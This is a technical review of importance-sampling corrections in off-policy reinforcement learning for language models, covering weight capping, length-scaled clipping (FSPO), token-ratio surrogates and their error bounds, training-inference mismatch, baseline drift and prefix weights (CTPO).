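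If each token's ratio is capped at c, the weight of a response of T tokens can still be as large as c^T, which is no practical limit for long responses when c is above 1. Each cap also lowers the average ratio slightly below 1, and these reductions compound across tokens. If capping removes 0.1% of the average ratio at each token and the tokens are independent, the average weight is about 0.37 at 1,000 tokens and 0.00005 at 10,000.

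**Discarding responses outside a range.** If responses with weights outside a range are discarded and the rest keep their exact weights, the estimate converges to Σ π R over the accepted responses, which is their contribution to the new model's average reward. In the example, a limit of 2 removes AA, the only response with a reward, so the estimate is always 0, which has no variance but is wrong. If the accepted responses instead get a weight of 1, as in some of verl's options, the sum uses the old model's probabilities, and the estimate is not corrected toward the new model.

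Discarding makes more sense than capping when an extreme weight indicates a faulty response or a numerical error. Li recommends capping when the data is clean and the mismatch is moderate, and discarding when the extreme responses are likely to be garbage. Li's summary also describes the capped version as unbiased, which is true only if no weight reaches the cap.

One way to limit the variance is to use the geometric mean of the token ratios, w^(1/T), as the training algorithm GSPO does. Shen and colleagues show that this weight corresponds to a distribution proportional to μ^(1−1/T) × π^(1/T). With two tokens, both models have an exponent of 1/2. With 10,000 tokens, the exponent on the new model is 0.0001, so the distribution is almost exactly the old model. At δ = 0.001, nearly all the weights at that length lie between 0.9985 and 1.0005, so the variance is low because the responses are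 barely reweighted.

The amount of correction also depends on length. A 100-token response and a 10,000-token response with the same average log ratio per token get the same geometric mean, although their exact weights could differ enormously. *ReSPO* (Chen, Ban and Hsieh, 2026) describes this as a length-dependent bias. Raising w to a fixed power such as 0.5 would also shrink the weights toward 1, but the exponent would not depend on length.

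Both papers propose smooth functions of the unnormalized w for training. VESPO uses w^a × e^(b(1−w)). With its settings for above-average responses, a = 2 and b = 3, the weight peaks at about 1.2 when w is two thirds and then declines, so AA's 2.56 becomes 0.06. The weight also approaches 0 as w does. Chen and colleagues object that this gives almost no weight to good responses that the new model has become less likely to write, and their version keeps a positive weight for those. Both functions are meant to control how much each response influences an update, and neither would be a sensible way to estimate the new model's average reward.

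### When a biased estimate is more accurate

The average squared error of an estimate from n responses is bias² + V/n, where V is the variance of one weighted reward. Setting this equal to V_exact/n gives the sample size at which a biased estimator loses its advantage:

n = (V_exact − V_biased) / bias².

In the two-token example, the cap at 2 gives (1.229 − 0.750) / 0.14² = 24.4, so the capped estimate has lower squared error than the exact weight for logs of up to 24 responses. The geometric mean gives (1.229 − 0.480) / 0.24² = 13, so it has lower squared error than the exact weight below 13 responses and ties with it at 13.

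Of these four estimators, the plain average has the lowest squared error with three or fewer responses, the geometric mean with 4 to 7, the cap with 8 to 24, and the exact weight with 25 or more. Collecting more responses favours the less biased estimators because it reduces V/n but leaves the bias unchanged. At the other extreme, *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) notes that a threshold of 0 always gives an estimate of 0.

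The crossover can come much later for long responses. At 10,000 tokens and δ = 0.001, one weighted reward can have a variance of about 22,000. A biased estimator with negligible variance and a bias of 0.5 would have the lower squared error until the log contained about 88,000 responses. But an estimate that is typically off by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 is useless, even if it has the lower squared error, and at the crossover the exact estimate is just as inaccurate.

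The bias is unknown in a real log, because calculating it requires the average reward that the analyst is trying to estimate. The example shows the direction of the tradeoff, but its crossover points do not apply to other cases.

### Why a fixed threshold treats long responses differently

Li illustrates the effect of length with an average ratio of 1.1 per token. Over 10 tokens the weight is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, which a typical threshold might allow. Over 100 tokens it is about 13,780, so the threshold would reject the response. Li concludes that the model would learn mainly from short answers, even when the long ones were just as good at each step.

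The arithmetic is right, but an ordinary log would almost never contain the long response in the illustration. Token ratios average 1 under the logging policy, as the same document says in a later derivation, so w also averages 1. Since w is never negative, the probability that it reaches 13,780 is at most 1 in 13,780. The short response, with a weight of 2.6, could be fairly common. Most long responses have small weights, although the illustration implies that they generally have large ones.

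A fixed threshold still affects long responses more, because the spread of ln w grows with √T. Take δ = 0.001 again and discard every response with a weight above 2:

| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of logged responses discarded | 0.9% | 12% | 3.6% |
| Share of the total weight discarded | 2% | 42% | 91% |

As responses get longer, the share of responses discarded first rises and then falls, because at 10,000 tokens most weights are far below 1. The share of the total weight discarded keeps rising. This second share equals the proportion of the new model's own responses that would fall above the threshold, so the rule keeps over 96% of the longest logged responses but removes most of what the new model would write at that length. Adding a lower limit would also discard many of the long responses with small weights.

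The same problem affects other rules. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) discard a whole training response if the divergence between the two models exceeds a limit at any token. They argue that ignoring only the tokens over the limit leaves the models just as far apart. But a longer response is more likely to contain such a token. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the limit, independently of the others, about 90% of responses with 1,000 tokens are kept, but only about 37% of those with 10,000. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues applied a fixed range of 0.5 to 5 to prefix weights, it clipped almost none of the early tokens in a response but up to 20% of the late ones.

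Li addresses this by applying the threshold to the geometric mean, which is 1.1 for both responses in the illustration, so both are treated the same. In a real log, however, this introduces the opposite bias. The geometric mean varies less when it is taken over more tokens, so a fixed range accepts long responses more readily than short ones.

### Clipping with a range that widens with length

Mao and colleagues proposed a range between these two extremes. Since the standard deviation of ln w grows with √T, they let the limits on ln w grow at the same rate:

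−c√T ≤ ln w ≤ c√T.

The method, called FSPO, uses the exact w within the range. During training, clipping stops a response from influencing the update once its weight has left the range in the direction the update favours. The paper compares FSPO with its own version of RLOO, which clips w to a fixed range, with GSPO, which clips the geometric mean of the token ratios, and with GRPO, which clips individual token ratios.

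Their formulas predict how often each kind of range excludes a response, assuming that ln w is normally distributed with a mean of zero. The table uses their measured spread of 0.0304 × √T and their setting of c = 0.03 for FSPO.

| Range | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| w between 0.6 and 1.67 | 9% | 60% | 87% |
| Geometric mean within 0.04% of 1 | 90% | 68% | 19% |
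| ln w within 0.03 × √T of 0 | 32% | 32% | 32% |

The clipping rates in training followed these patterns, although the levels differed, partly because clipping acts on only one side of the range for any given response. To measure how much acceptance varied with length, Mao and colleagues halved the average relative deviation of the acceptance rate from its mean across lengths. A value of 0 would mean that responses of every length were accepted equally often. With responses under 1,000 tokens excluded, the value was 0.162 for RLOO, 0.264 for GSPO and 0.037 for FSPO.

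They then trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and averaged the scores across the MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 benchmarks. Each cell shows the best score during training and the final score.

| Method | 1.7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.06 / 26.37 | 47.66 / 47.05 |
| RLOO with a fixed range | 29.43 / 28.39 | 47.80 / 46.14 |
| GSPO | 28.17 / 28.17 | 46.97 / 46.83 |
| FSPO | 29.16 / 29.16 | 49.79 / 48.98 |

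FSPO finished first with both models, although RLOO reached a slightly higher peak with the smaller one. RLOO's responses became very long late in training, and much of the extra text was filler. Mao and colleagues suggest that this happened because the fixed range clipped many long wrong answers, so the model was penalized too little for them.

FSPO's range is also much wider than RLOO's for long responses, which could have explained its advantage. At 10,000 tokens, it allows weights of up to e^3, or about 20. The researchers therefore trained another version of RLOO with a fixed upper limit of 20, and it did no better than the original. This is reasonable evidence that widening the range with response length matters, and not just having a wide range. But they used a single random seed and did not search the settings exhaustively, and each AIME test has only 30 questions. FSPO's lead of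 about two points with the 8B model could shrink or disappear if the experiment were repeated.

Mao and colleagues also assume that ln w has a mean of zero, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. If ln w is normal and w averages 1, the mean of ln w must be minus half its variance. Given the spread they measured, the mean would be −4.6 at 10,000 tokens, where the standard deviation is 3.0. Yet they found means close to zero at all lengths. Perhaps the normal approximation fails in the extreme upper tail, which largely determines the average weight, or perhaps the recorded probabilities were not exactly those used to generate the responses. If the mean does drift downward in another system, a range centred on zero will again exclude more long responses than short ones. They say that settings very different from theirs may need a correction for this.

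Treating all lengths alike also means that the weights have no fixed limit. With c = 0.03, the largest weight within the range is 1.35 at 100 tokens, 20 at 10,000 and about 400 at 40,000, so a single long response can still dominate an update.

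## Training on another model's responses with token ratios

Training algorithms can weight each token's part of the update by that token's ratio alone, which avoids the product of ratios. The updates then vary much less, but they follow the gradient of a different objective, which resembles the average reward only while the two models are close.

### The policy gradient with fresh responses

Training changes the model's parameters to raise the average reward, J(π) = E_π[R]. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of change that raises a quantity fastest. In the bandit framing, the gradient for one prompt is

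∇J = Σ_y R(x, y) ∇π(y | x) = Σ_y π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇ln π(y | x) = E_π[R ∇ln π(y | x)].

The middle step uses the identity ∇ln π = ∇π / π. The gradient ∇ln π(y | x), called the score, is the direction that makes the response more likely. The REINFORCE algorithm samples responses and moves the parameters along each response's score in proportion to that response's reward.

In the token-level framing, each token has its own score, which multiplies only the rewards that arrive from that token onward:

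∇J = E_π[Σ_t G_t ∇ln π(y_t | s_t)], where G_t = r_t + … + r_T.

Earlier rewards drop out because a token's score averages zero at every prefix:

Σ_a π(a | s) ∇ln π(a | s) = ∇Σ_a π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0.

With a terminal reward, G_t equals R at every token. The token scores add up to the response's score, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The two formulas therefore give the same result for each response, so they have the same average and variance.

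*AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) makes this point while correcting an earlier claim that treating tokens as separate actions increases the variance. Jang adds that when rewards arrive at each token, the token-level version has lower variance because it leaves out past rewards. This is usually true, but not always. In the earlier two-token example, a first A earns 1 and a second A after it earns −1. If the model picks A with the same probability, 0.5, at both positions, the whole-response estimate of the gradient is 0 for every response, which is correct. The token-level estimate is 2 for AB and −2 for AA, so it is correct only on average.

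Jang attributes the podcast's claim that variance grows with the square of the length to the number of terms. The variance of a sum over T tokens includes T variances and T(T−1)/2 covariances, whichever framing produced the sum. Quadratic growth is a worst case. With a constant reward, the covariances are all zero and the variance grows only in proportion to T.

### Two gradients from old responses

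The choice of unit starts to matter when the responses come from another policy. Multiplying and dividing by μ(y | x) gives the whole-response version of the gradient, which is exact. The token-ratio version puts ρ_t in place of w:

- whole-response: E_μ[R Σ_t w ∇ln π(y_t | s_t)]
- token-ratio: E_μ[R Σ_t ρ_t ∇ln π(y_t | s_t)].

In the original two-token example, only AA earns a reward. The old model picks A with probability 0.5, and the new model picks it with probability p = 0.8. Suppose p is the new model's only parameter. The average reward is p², so the true gradient is 2p, or 1.6. The score of each A is 1/p = 1.25. Whole-response weighting gives 0.25 × 2.56 × (1.25 + 1.25) = 1.6, and token ratios give 0.25 × 1.6 × (1.25 + 1.25) = 1.0. The token-ratio estimate is too small, but its variance for one logged response is 3.00, compared with 7.68 for whole-response weighting.

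For the token at position t, the full weight has three parts:

w = (ρ_1 × … × ρ_{t−1}) × ρ_t × (ρ_{t+1} × … × ρ_T).

Each of the three parts corrects a different mismatch between the models. *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* lists the same mismatches, and all three occur in the frozen-rice example.

| Mismatch | Frozen-rice example | Ratios that correct it |
|---|---|---|
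| Action: the models choose differently at the same prefix | After "Yes", μ writes "promptly" 40% of the time and π 80% | The token's own |
| Prefix: the models reach a prefix at different rates | μ begins with "Yes" 50% of the time and π 75% | Those of earlier tokens |
| Continuation value: the models finish a response differently | "Yes" leads to an average reward of 0.66 under μ and 0.82 under π | Those of later tokens |

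A token ratio corrects only the action mismatch, while prefix weights also correct the prefix mismatch. The bandit framing treats the whole response as a single action, so it has no prefix or continuation-value mismatch.

The uncorrected mismatches can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose "No" had a 0.7 chance of a thumbs-up instead of 0.5. The new model would still do better by beginning with "Yes", which would give it a 0.82 chance. But the token-ratio gradient would make "Yes" less likely, because it would use the old model's 0.66 chance. That chance is lower because the old model usually followed "Yes" with the worse answer.

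### The surrogate objective

The token-ratio gradient is nevertheless the exact gradient of something. Since ∇ρ_t = ρ_t ∇ln π(y_t | s_t), it is the gradient of E_μ[R Σ_t ρ_t]. As with the single token ratio earlier, E_μ[ρ_t R] is the average reward when only token t comes from the new model. The surrogate objective adds up the gains from these one-token changes:

L(π) = J(μ) + Σ_t (E_μ[ρ_t R] − J(μ)).

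In the two-token example, changing either token alone raises the average reward from 0.25 to 0.40, a gain of 0.15. The surrogate is therefore 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.55, while the true average reward is 0.64. The surrogate omits the 0.09 gained from changing both tokens together.

| New model's probability of A | True average reward | Surrogate | True gradient | Token-ratio gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
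| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The surrogate is tangent to the true curve at the old model, so the two have the same value and slope there. The gap between them widens as the new model moves away from the old one. Han and Hu describe the surrogate in general as a linear approximation in the space of policies.

Sham Kakade and John Langford studied this kind of objective in 2002. They wrote it as J(μ) plus the average advantage of the new model's token choices at the old model's prefixes, summed over positions, with advantages based on the old model's continuation values. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *FlashREINFORCE* that, with a terminal reward, an algorithm can use R in place of the advantage without changing the average gradient. The algorithm therefore doesn't need a learned value for each prefix.

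*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced TRPO, notes that the surrogate ignores changes in how often the policy visits each state. TRPO limits the divergence between the two policies so that these changes stay small. Its successor PPO uses the same surrogate but clips the token ratios instead.

Pang and He (2020) used token weights for text generation in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, where they trained models to summarize, translate and write questions using only human-written references. They started with prefix weights, but training converged slowly and was sensitive to its settings, so they kept only each token's own ratio. This was biased, as they acknowledged, and it left the prefixes distributed as in the human-written references.

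Pang and He's method, GOLD, also lacks a denominator, because nobody knows how likely a human writer was to choose each word. They treated every reference as equally likely, so the denominator became a constant they could drop. This leaves the model's own probability for each token as the weight, so training concentrates on tokens to which it already assigns high probability.

With a terminal reward of 1 for every reference, GOLD raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference text) for question generation from 14.23 to 14.96. On one summarization benchmark, the ROUGE-2 score (another overlap measure) barely changed, from 17.10 to 17.16. Adding estimated rewards at each token raised the scores more, to 16.10 BLEU and 17.81 ROUGE-2. GOLD is an early example of the token-level approximation, but its results give little evidence of how well true token ratios correct for an old policy.

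### When the first-order approximation holds

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, give a short justification for token ratios. The authors, who are on Alibaba's Qwen team, write each ratio as ρ_t = 1 + δ_t and expand the product:

w = (1 + δ_1) × … × (1 + δ_T) ≈ 1 + δ_1 + … + δ_T.

The approximation leaves out products such as δ_1δ_2, which are tiny when each δ_t is small. The gradient of the right-hand side is the sum of the gradients of the token ratios. Multiplying this sum by the reward and averaging over the old responses therefore gives the token-ratio gradient.

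But a small δ_t at each token is not enough, because the number of omitted products grows much faster than the number of tokens. If every δ_t is 0.01, the two sides compare as follows.

| Tokens | Product of the ratios | 1 plus the sum of δ_t |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 2.70 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 | 11 |

A 100-token response has 4,950 pairs of tokens. Each pair contributes only 0.0001, but together they add 0.495, which is most of the gap.

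This test is harsh, because a real response usually has some ratios above 1 and some below. A more realistic test uses the chi-squared divergence from the previous section, which is the average of δ_t² under the old model. With a divergence of 0.001 per token, the sum of the δ_t averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 at 100 tokens, 1 at 1,000 and 3.2 at 10,000. The approximate weight, 1 plus this sum, is negative for about 16% of 1,000-token responses and 38% of 10,000-token responses, although a true weight is never negative.

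The approximation is therefore good when the total divergence over the response is well below 1. At a divergence of 0.001 per token, it is good for responses of up to a few hundred tokens. For longer responses, the two gradients weight responses differently. A typical response of 10,000 tokens has a whole-response weight of about 0.007, but its token ratios are all close to 1, so token ratios give it about 150 times as much influence as it has in the exact gradient.

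The same calculation shows why token ratios are much less noisy. If every reward is 1, an estimate based on the sum has a variance of 10 at 10,000 tokens, compared with about 22,000 for the exact weight.

An approximation can be poor for individual responses but good on average. For any two positions, δ_iδ_j averages zero under the old model, so omitting these products biases the estimate only if they are correlated with the reward. They are correlated in the two-token example, where only AA is rewarded and its product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Multiplying this by AA's probability of 0.25 gives the missing 0.09. If the reward in this example depended on only one of the two tokens, omitting the product would not bias the estimate, because each model picks the two tokens independently.

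### Bounds on the error

Researchers can bound the gap between J and L without knowing how the reward depends on the tokens. The standard bound assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of at most T tokens. It uses the total variation distance between the models' next-token distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Let ε be the largest such distance at any prefix the models could reach.

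The argument uses an identity for the true improvement, J(π) − J(μ). It equals the new model's average gain from each token choice, measured with the old model's continuation values, at the prefixes the new model reaches. The surrogate measures the same gains at the old model's prefixes, so the error depends on two quantities:

- the average gain or loss from one token choice, which is at most 2ε
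- the total variation distance between the two models' prefixes before token t, which is at most (t − 1)ε.

The error at token t is at most twice the product of these. Adding up over all tokens gives

|J(π) − L(π)| ≤ 2T(T − 1)ε².

In the two-token example, ε is 0.3, so the bound is 0.36. The actual error is 0.09.

One version of the bound uses κ, the largest KL divergence at any reachable prefix. Since ε² is at most κ/2, the error is at most T(T − 1)κ. Li and colleagues derive two bounds that grow more slowly with length. The first uses the fact that KL divergence adds up over tokens, so the distance between the prefix distributions grows at most with √t. The second replaces this growing distance with a fixed limit based on K, the average KL divergence summed over the whole response. They calculate the bounds for 4,096 tokens, with κ = 0.0001 and K = 0.01.

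| Growth with length | Bound | Value at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| T² | T(T − 1)κ | 1,677 |
| T^1.5, for κ up to 2/T | (4/3) × T^1.5 × κ | 35.0 |
| T, for fixed K | 2T × √(κK) | 8.2 |

If the largest total variation distances are also known, and are 0.005 for one token and 0.05 for the whole response, the last bound falls to 4.1. To guarantee that an update improves the model, the surrogate would still have to predict a gain of more than 4.1, but the real gain cannot exceed 1, the largest possible reward. The preprint calls its guarantee non-vacuous, but these numbers support the weaker claim in the conference abstract by Li and colleagues, that the method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds".

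The bound that grows with T also assumes that K stays fixed as responses get longer. If every token can differ by κ, K can grow to Tκ, and the bound becomes 2T^1.5 × κ. At 4,096 tokens that equals 52, which is worse than the 35 from the T^1.5 bound.

With a predicted gain of 0.05, the T^1.5 bound guarantees improvement only if κ is about 700 times smaller than in the table. In real training, κ tends to be larger than in the table. The spread that Mao and colleagues measured implies an average KL divergence of about 0.0005 per token, and κ is at least as large as the average because it is a maximum over every prefix the models could reach. Hu and colleagues prove a bound that is easier to estimate because it uses only averages over the old model's prefixes. But with an average KL divergence of 0.0001 at every token, its value at 4,096 tokens is about 2,500.

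Discarding responses whose divergence exceeds a limit does not restore the guaranteed bound. Li and colleagues explain that the bound applies only if every reachable prefix is within the limit, in which case no responses would be discarded. They suggest using the share of accepted responses to test this assumption and keeping that share above 70%.

A bound has to cover the worst possible rewards and differences between the models, and the real error may be far smaller, so these results do not show that token ratios fail on long responses. The case for using token ratios on long responses rests on experiments rather than on a guarantee. In the Qwen team's runs, for example, training with token ratios was stable with responses of up to 32,768 tokens.

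### Staleness and training-inference mismatch

The difference between the two models has two sources. Zheng and colleagues separate them by inserting the old model's probability as the training software calculates it, π_old:

ρ_t = [π_old(y_t | s_t) / μ(y_t | s_t)] × [π(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t)].

The left-hand factor is the training-inference mismatch, and the right-hand factor is staleness. Suppose the generation software gives a token a probability of 0.40, the training software gives it 0.42 with the same parameters, and an update raises this to 0.50. The mismatch factor is then 1.05, the staleness factor is about 1.19, and their product, the token ratio, is 1.25.

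Responses become stale when training keeps using them while the model changes. Training systems often split a large batch of responses into smaller batches and update the model after each one, so the model has been updated several times before it trains on the last responses. In systems that generate and train at the same time, different parts of one response can come from different versions of the model. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) note in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that staleness is worst for long agent tasks, some of which take hours or days.

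Training-inference mismatch exists even before the first update. The training and inference programs may use different numerical precision or add numbers in a different order, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. Marek and Ryabinin point out that in one 4-bit format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2.

The effect can be much larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, because a rounding difference can change which ones. Li and colleagues describe a token whose probability is 0.9 during generation and about 0.001 during training. Its ratio is about 1/900, although they give the inverse, 900.

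PPO-style clipping limits how far updates can move the model, so it helps with staleness but cannot remove a mismatch that was there from the start. In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and Fu (2025) therefore consider the bias of token ratios tolerable when it comes only from parameter updates, but not when the mismatch is large and has several causes. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats training-inference mismatch as an optimization problem rather than a fixed numerical artifact, and proposes a learning-rate schedule to control it.

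If the training software recomputes the old probability rather than using the recorded one, the denominator in the example becomes 0.42 instead of 0.40, and the ratio no longer includes the mismatch factor. When the Qwen team omitted this factor, training soon collapsed.

Even with the right denominator, the surrogate measures improvement over the policy that generated the responses. Han and Hu point out that this policy may be worse than the current model in the training software. Suppose the model scores 0.50 in the generation software and 0.53 in the training software. An update that lowers the training-software score to 0.52 still improves on the policy that generated the responses, but it makes the trained model worse.

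### Baselines with truncated ratios

Training algorithms usually subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce variance. A common choice is the group mean, the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. With exact token ratios, subtracting a constant leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the weighted scores average zero at every prefix:

Σ_a μ(a | s) × ρ(a | s) × ∇ln π(a | s) = Σ_a ∇π(a | s) = 0.

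(The group mean includes the response's own reward, but this only scales the average gradient by a constant.)

Truncating the ratios breaks this equality. In the two-token example, the new model's scores are 1.25 for A and −5 for B. With exact ratios, the average weighted score is 0.5 × 1.6 × 1.25 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 0. Capping the ratios at 1.4 changes the average to 0.5 × 1.4 × 1.25 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = −0.125. A constant reward of 1 contains no information about which token is better, but with the cap it would push the probability of A down from 0.8 toward the old model's 0.5.

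Marek and Ryabinin call this effect drift. It also occurs when an algorithm uses no ratios. They argue that it makes training unstable because each update pulls the model toward the policy that generated the responses, which is an imperfect copy of the model. After the update, the system makes a new copy, and the error can build up.

An experiment tested part of this explanation by slightly altering the copy of Qwen3-1.7B that generated responses to arithmetic puzzles. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0, and most stable with the group mean subtracted from the rewards. This fits the explanation, since subtracting the group mean brings the average reward close to zero and so reduces the drift.

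Subtracting the group mean does not remove the drift entirely, because the average reward after a particular prefix can still be above or below that mean. Suppose the reward in the two-token example is 1 if the first token is A and 0 otherwise, regardless of the second token, and the model has separate probabilities of choosing A as the second token after a first A and after a first B, both currently 0.8. The group mean is about 0.5, so responses that begin with A have an advantage of 0.5 and the others have −0.5. With ratios capped at 1.4, the average update to the probability that the second token is A is 0.5 × (−0.125) = −0.0625 after a first A and +0.0625 after a first B. The correct update is zero in both cases.

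Han and Hu derive the general form of this bias in an October 2026 note. They take the average score with truncated ratios at each prefix and add up these averages over the response. The bias is the covariance between this sum and the reward. It is zero when the ratios are exact but generally nonzero when they are truncated, because different responses pass through different prefixes.

With whole-response weights, the corresponding average is the same for every response to a prompt. Subtracting the group mean makes the rewards sum to zero, so this constant cancels. Han and Hu conclude that the group mean is enough for whole-response weights but not for truncated token ratios.

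Truncating whole-response weights can still bias the gradient. Han and Hu do not count this bias because they measure against a target that already includes the truncation. In the example with the irrelevant second token, capping w at 2 gives that token an average update of −0.175 after a first A, when it should be zero. The group mean adds no further bias.

Marek and Ryabinin's solution for token-level gradients is score centering, which subtracts the average score at each prefix from the chosen token's score. They also combine it with importance ratios, and Han and Hu recommend it whenever an algorithm truncates token ratios. In the example, score centering subtracts −0.125 from each weighted score, so the average update to the irrelevant token becomes zero.

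The calculation is practical because averaging at one prefix requires a sum over only the vocabulary, whereas the whole-response version would require a sum over every possible response. Marek and Ryabinin store the generation software's probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens and estimate the rest from the training software. A baseline equal to the exact expected reward at each prefix would also remove the drift, but it would require a learned value for every prefix. Neither method corrects the mismatch in prefixes or continuation values, because the responses still come from the old model.

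## Weighting prefixes, segments or turns

A weight can also cover part of a response, such as everything up to a given token, a paragraph of reasoning, or one reply in a conversation. If the weight is the exact product of the token ratios in that part, it corrects more of the difference between the models than a single token ratio does and usually varies less than the whole-response weight. But many published algorithms replace the product with a geometric mean, which loses most of the extra correction.

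### The prefix weight in CTPO

Zhang and colleagues propose an algorithm called Cumulative Token Policy Optimization (CTPO), which gives token t the prefix weight w_t = ρ_1 × … × ρ_t. They start from a form of the policy gradient that credits each token with its advantage under the new model, A^π:

∇J = E_π[Σ_t A^π(s_t, y_t) ∇ln π(y_t | s_t)] = E_μ[Σ_t w_t A^π(s_t, y_t) ∇ln π(y_t | s_t)].

The proof of the second equality treats each position separately. The advantage and the score at position t depend only on the first t tokens, so later tokens have no effect on the average. Multiplying by w_t changes the probability of the first t tokens from the old model's to the new model's.

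The whole-response weight would also give the right average, but it includes the ratios of the later tokens, whose product averages 1 and so only adds variance:

Var(w) = Var(w_t) + E_μ[w_t² × Var(ρ_{t+1} × … × ρ_T | first t tokens)].

In the earlier example of 10,000 tokens with a chi-squared divergence of 0.001 per token, w has a variance of about 22,000. The prefix weight has a variance of about 147 at the midpoint and equals w at the last token. This comparison is for a single position, but an update sums terms from every position. Covariances between those terms can offset some of the reduction in variance, as with per-decision estimates of the average reward.

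Because the spread of ln w_t grows with √t, CTPO widens its clipping range at the same rate. It uses limits of −0.025√t and 0.05√t on ln w_t, which allow these weights:

| Token position | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 1.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 4.9 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 88 |

In training, this range clipped about 5–10% of tokens at every position. But the upper limit applies only to responses with above-average rewards. If a response has a below-average reward and a prefix weight of 500, the weight still multiplies its update by 500. Clipping also introduces bias, which the proof does not cover.

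### The proof and the terminal reward

Like GRPO, CTPO has no value model, so it compares the finished response's reward with the group mean and uses the result as the advantage of every token, instead of estimating A^π. The proof no longer holds with this advantage, because the reward also depends on the tokens after position t, which the old model generated.

Let Q^μ(s_t, y_t) be the average reward when the old model continues from the first t tokens. Once those tokens are fixed, so are w_t and the score, and only R still varies:

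E_μ[w_t R | y_1, …, y_t] = w_t Q^μ(s_t, y_t).

Averaging over the first t tokens then gives

E_μ[w_t R ∇ln π(y_t | s_t)] = E_π[Q^μ(s_t, y_t) ∇ln π(y_t | s_t)].

The prefixes on the right occur as often as they would under the new model, so the weight has removed the prefix mismatch. But the value is still the old model's, so the continuation mismatch remains. Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't help, because that average is the same whatever the continuation.

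The original two-token example, in which only AA earns a reward, shows how much this matters.

| Weight and reward signal | Gradient from token 1 | Gradient from token 2 | Total | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratio, R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.00 |
| Prefix weight, R | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 5.07 |
| Whole-response weight, R | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 7.68 |
| Prefix weight, new model's expected reward | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.84 |

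The true gradient is 1.6. With R as the signal, prefix weights fully correct the last token but correct the first token only by its own ratio. In the variant of the frozen-rice example where "No" has a 0.7 chance of a thumbs-up, token ratios wrongly made "Yes" less likely as an opening. Prefix weights make the same mistake, because the first token's prefix weight is the same as its token ratio.

CTPO's published objective also differs from the gradient in the proof. In the proof, the advantage at position t applies only to token t. The objective contains w_t, so differentiating it also applies that advantage to every earlier token, unless the software treats the earlier ratios as constants. When every position has the same advantage, the first token of a 1,000-token response receives it 1,000 times and the last token once, even if the two models are identical. In the two-token example, the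 total becomes 2.1 instead of 1.3.

In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) derived the same prefix correction a few months before CTPO. They avoid the repeated credit with a stop-gradient, which treats the weight as a constant. Their exact result also requires the new model's advantage, and their algorithm also replaces it with a single advantage for the whole response.

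### What a value model would change

A value model predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. If it predicted the new model's average reward after each token, prefix weights would give the exact gradient, as in the last row of the table. But a value model trained in the usual way on logged responses learns to predict the old model's average reward. Using its predictions in place of R reduces the noise but leaves the average gradient in the example at 1.3.

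Learning the new model's values requires fresh responses or a correction to the old ones. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows in its proof that multiplying the logged reward by the ratios of all the later tokens makes its average equal the new model's value. Combining this correction with the prefix weight brings back the full product, w.

There is also an exact way to use the old model's values. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, rewrites the earlier identity for the true improvement using prefix weights:

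J(π) − J(μ) = E_μ[Σ_t w_t A^μ(s_t, y_t)],

where A^μ is the old model's advantage. In the two-token example, the terms for the two positions are 0.15 and 0.24, which add up to the true improvement of 0.39. Differentiating the whole weight, including the earlier ratios, gives the correct gradient of 1.6. Here the credit to earlier tokens is necessary, because it accounts for how they change the chance of reaching a good prefix. It causes trouble in CTPO's objective because one response-level advantage stands in for all the separate token advantages.

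Many teams avoid value models because they usually require training another large network and keeping it in memory, and that network must learn to estimate the value of unfinished solutions from rewards for finished ones. *HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) describes token-level value estimation as "costly and nontrivial" in this setting. Comparing several responses to the same prompt is simpler, but it doesn't show which part of a response was good.

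### Less variable versions of the prefix weight

Even with perfect values, the prefix weight can still be a product of thousands of ratios. Lei and colleagues' method, MinPRO, replaces the product of the earlier ratios with the smallest of them. If the earlier ratios are 1.5, 1.5 and 0.8, the new model is 1.8 times as likely as the old one to write the prefix, but MinPRO multiplies the next token's ratio by 0.8. The minimum never rises as the response gets longer, so MinPRO tends to give later tokens less weight whether or not the new model favours the prefix.

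Siboni instead raises the product of the earlier ratios to a power α between 0 and 1 and multiplies the result by the current token's ratio. An α of 0 gives the token ratio, and an α of 1 gives the full prefix weight. Siboni tested this on six-token sequences with a four-token vocabulary, a setting small enough to calculate every quantity exactly. The reward depended only on the last token, and the two models differed greatly.

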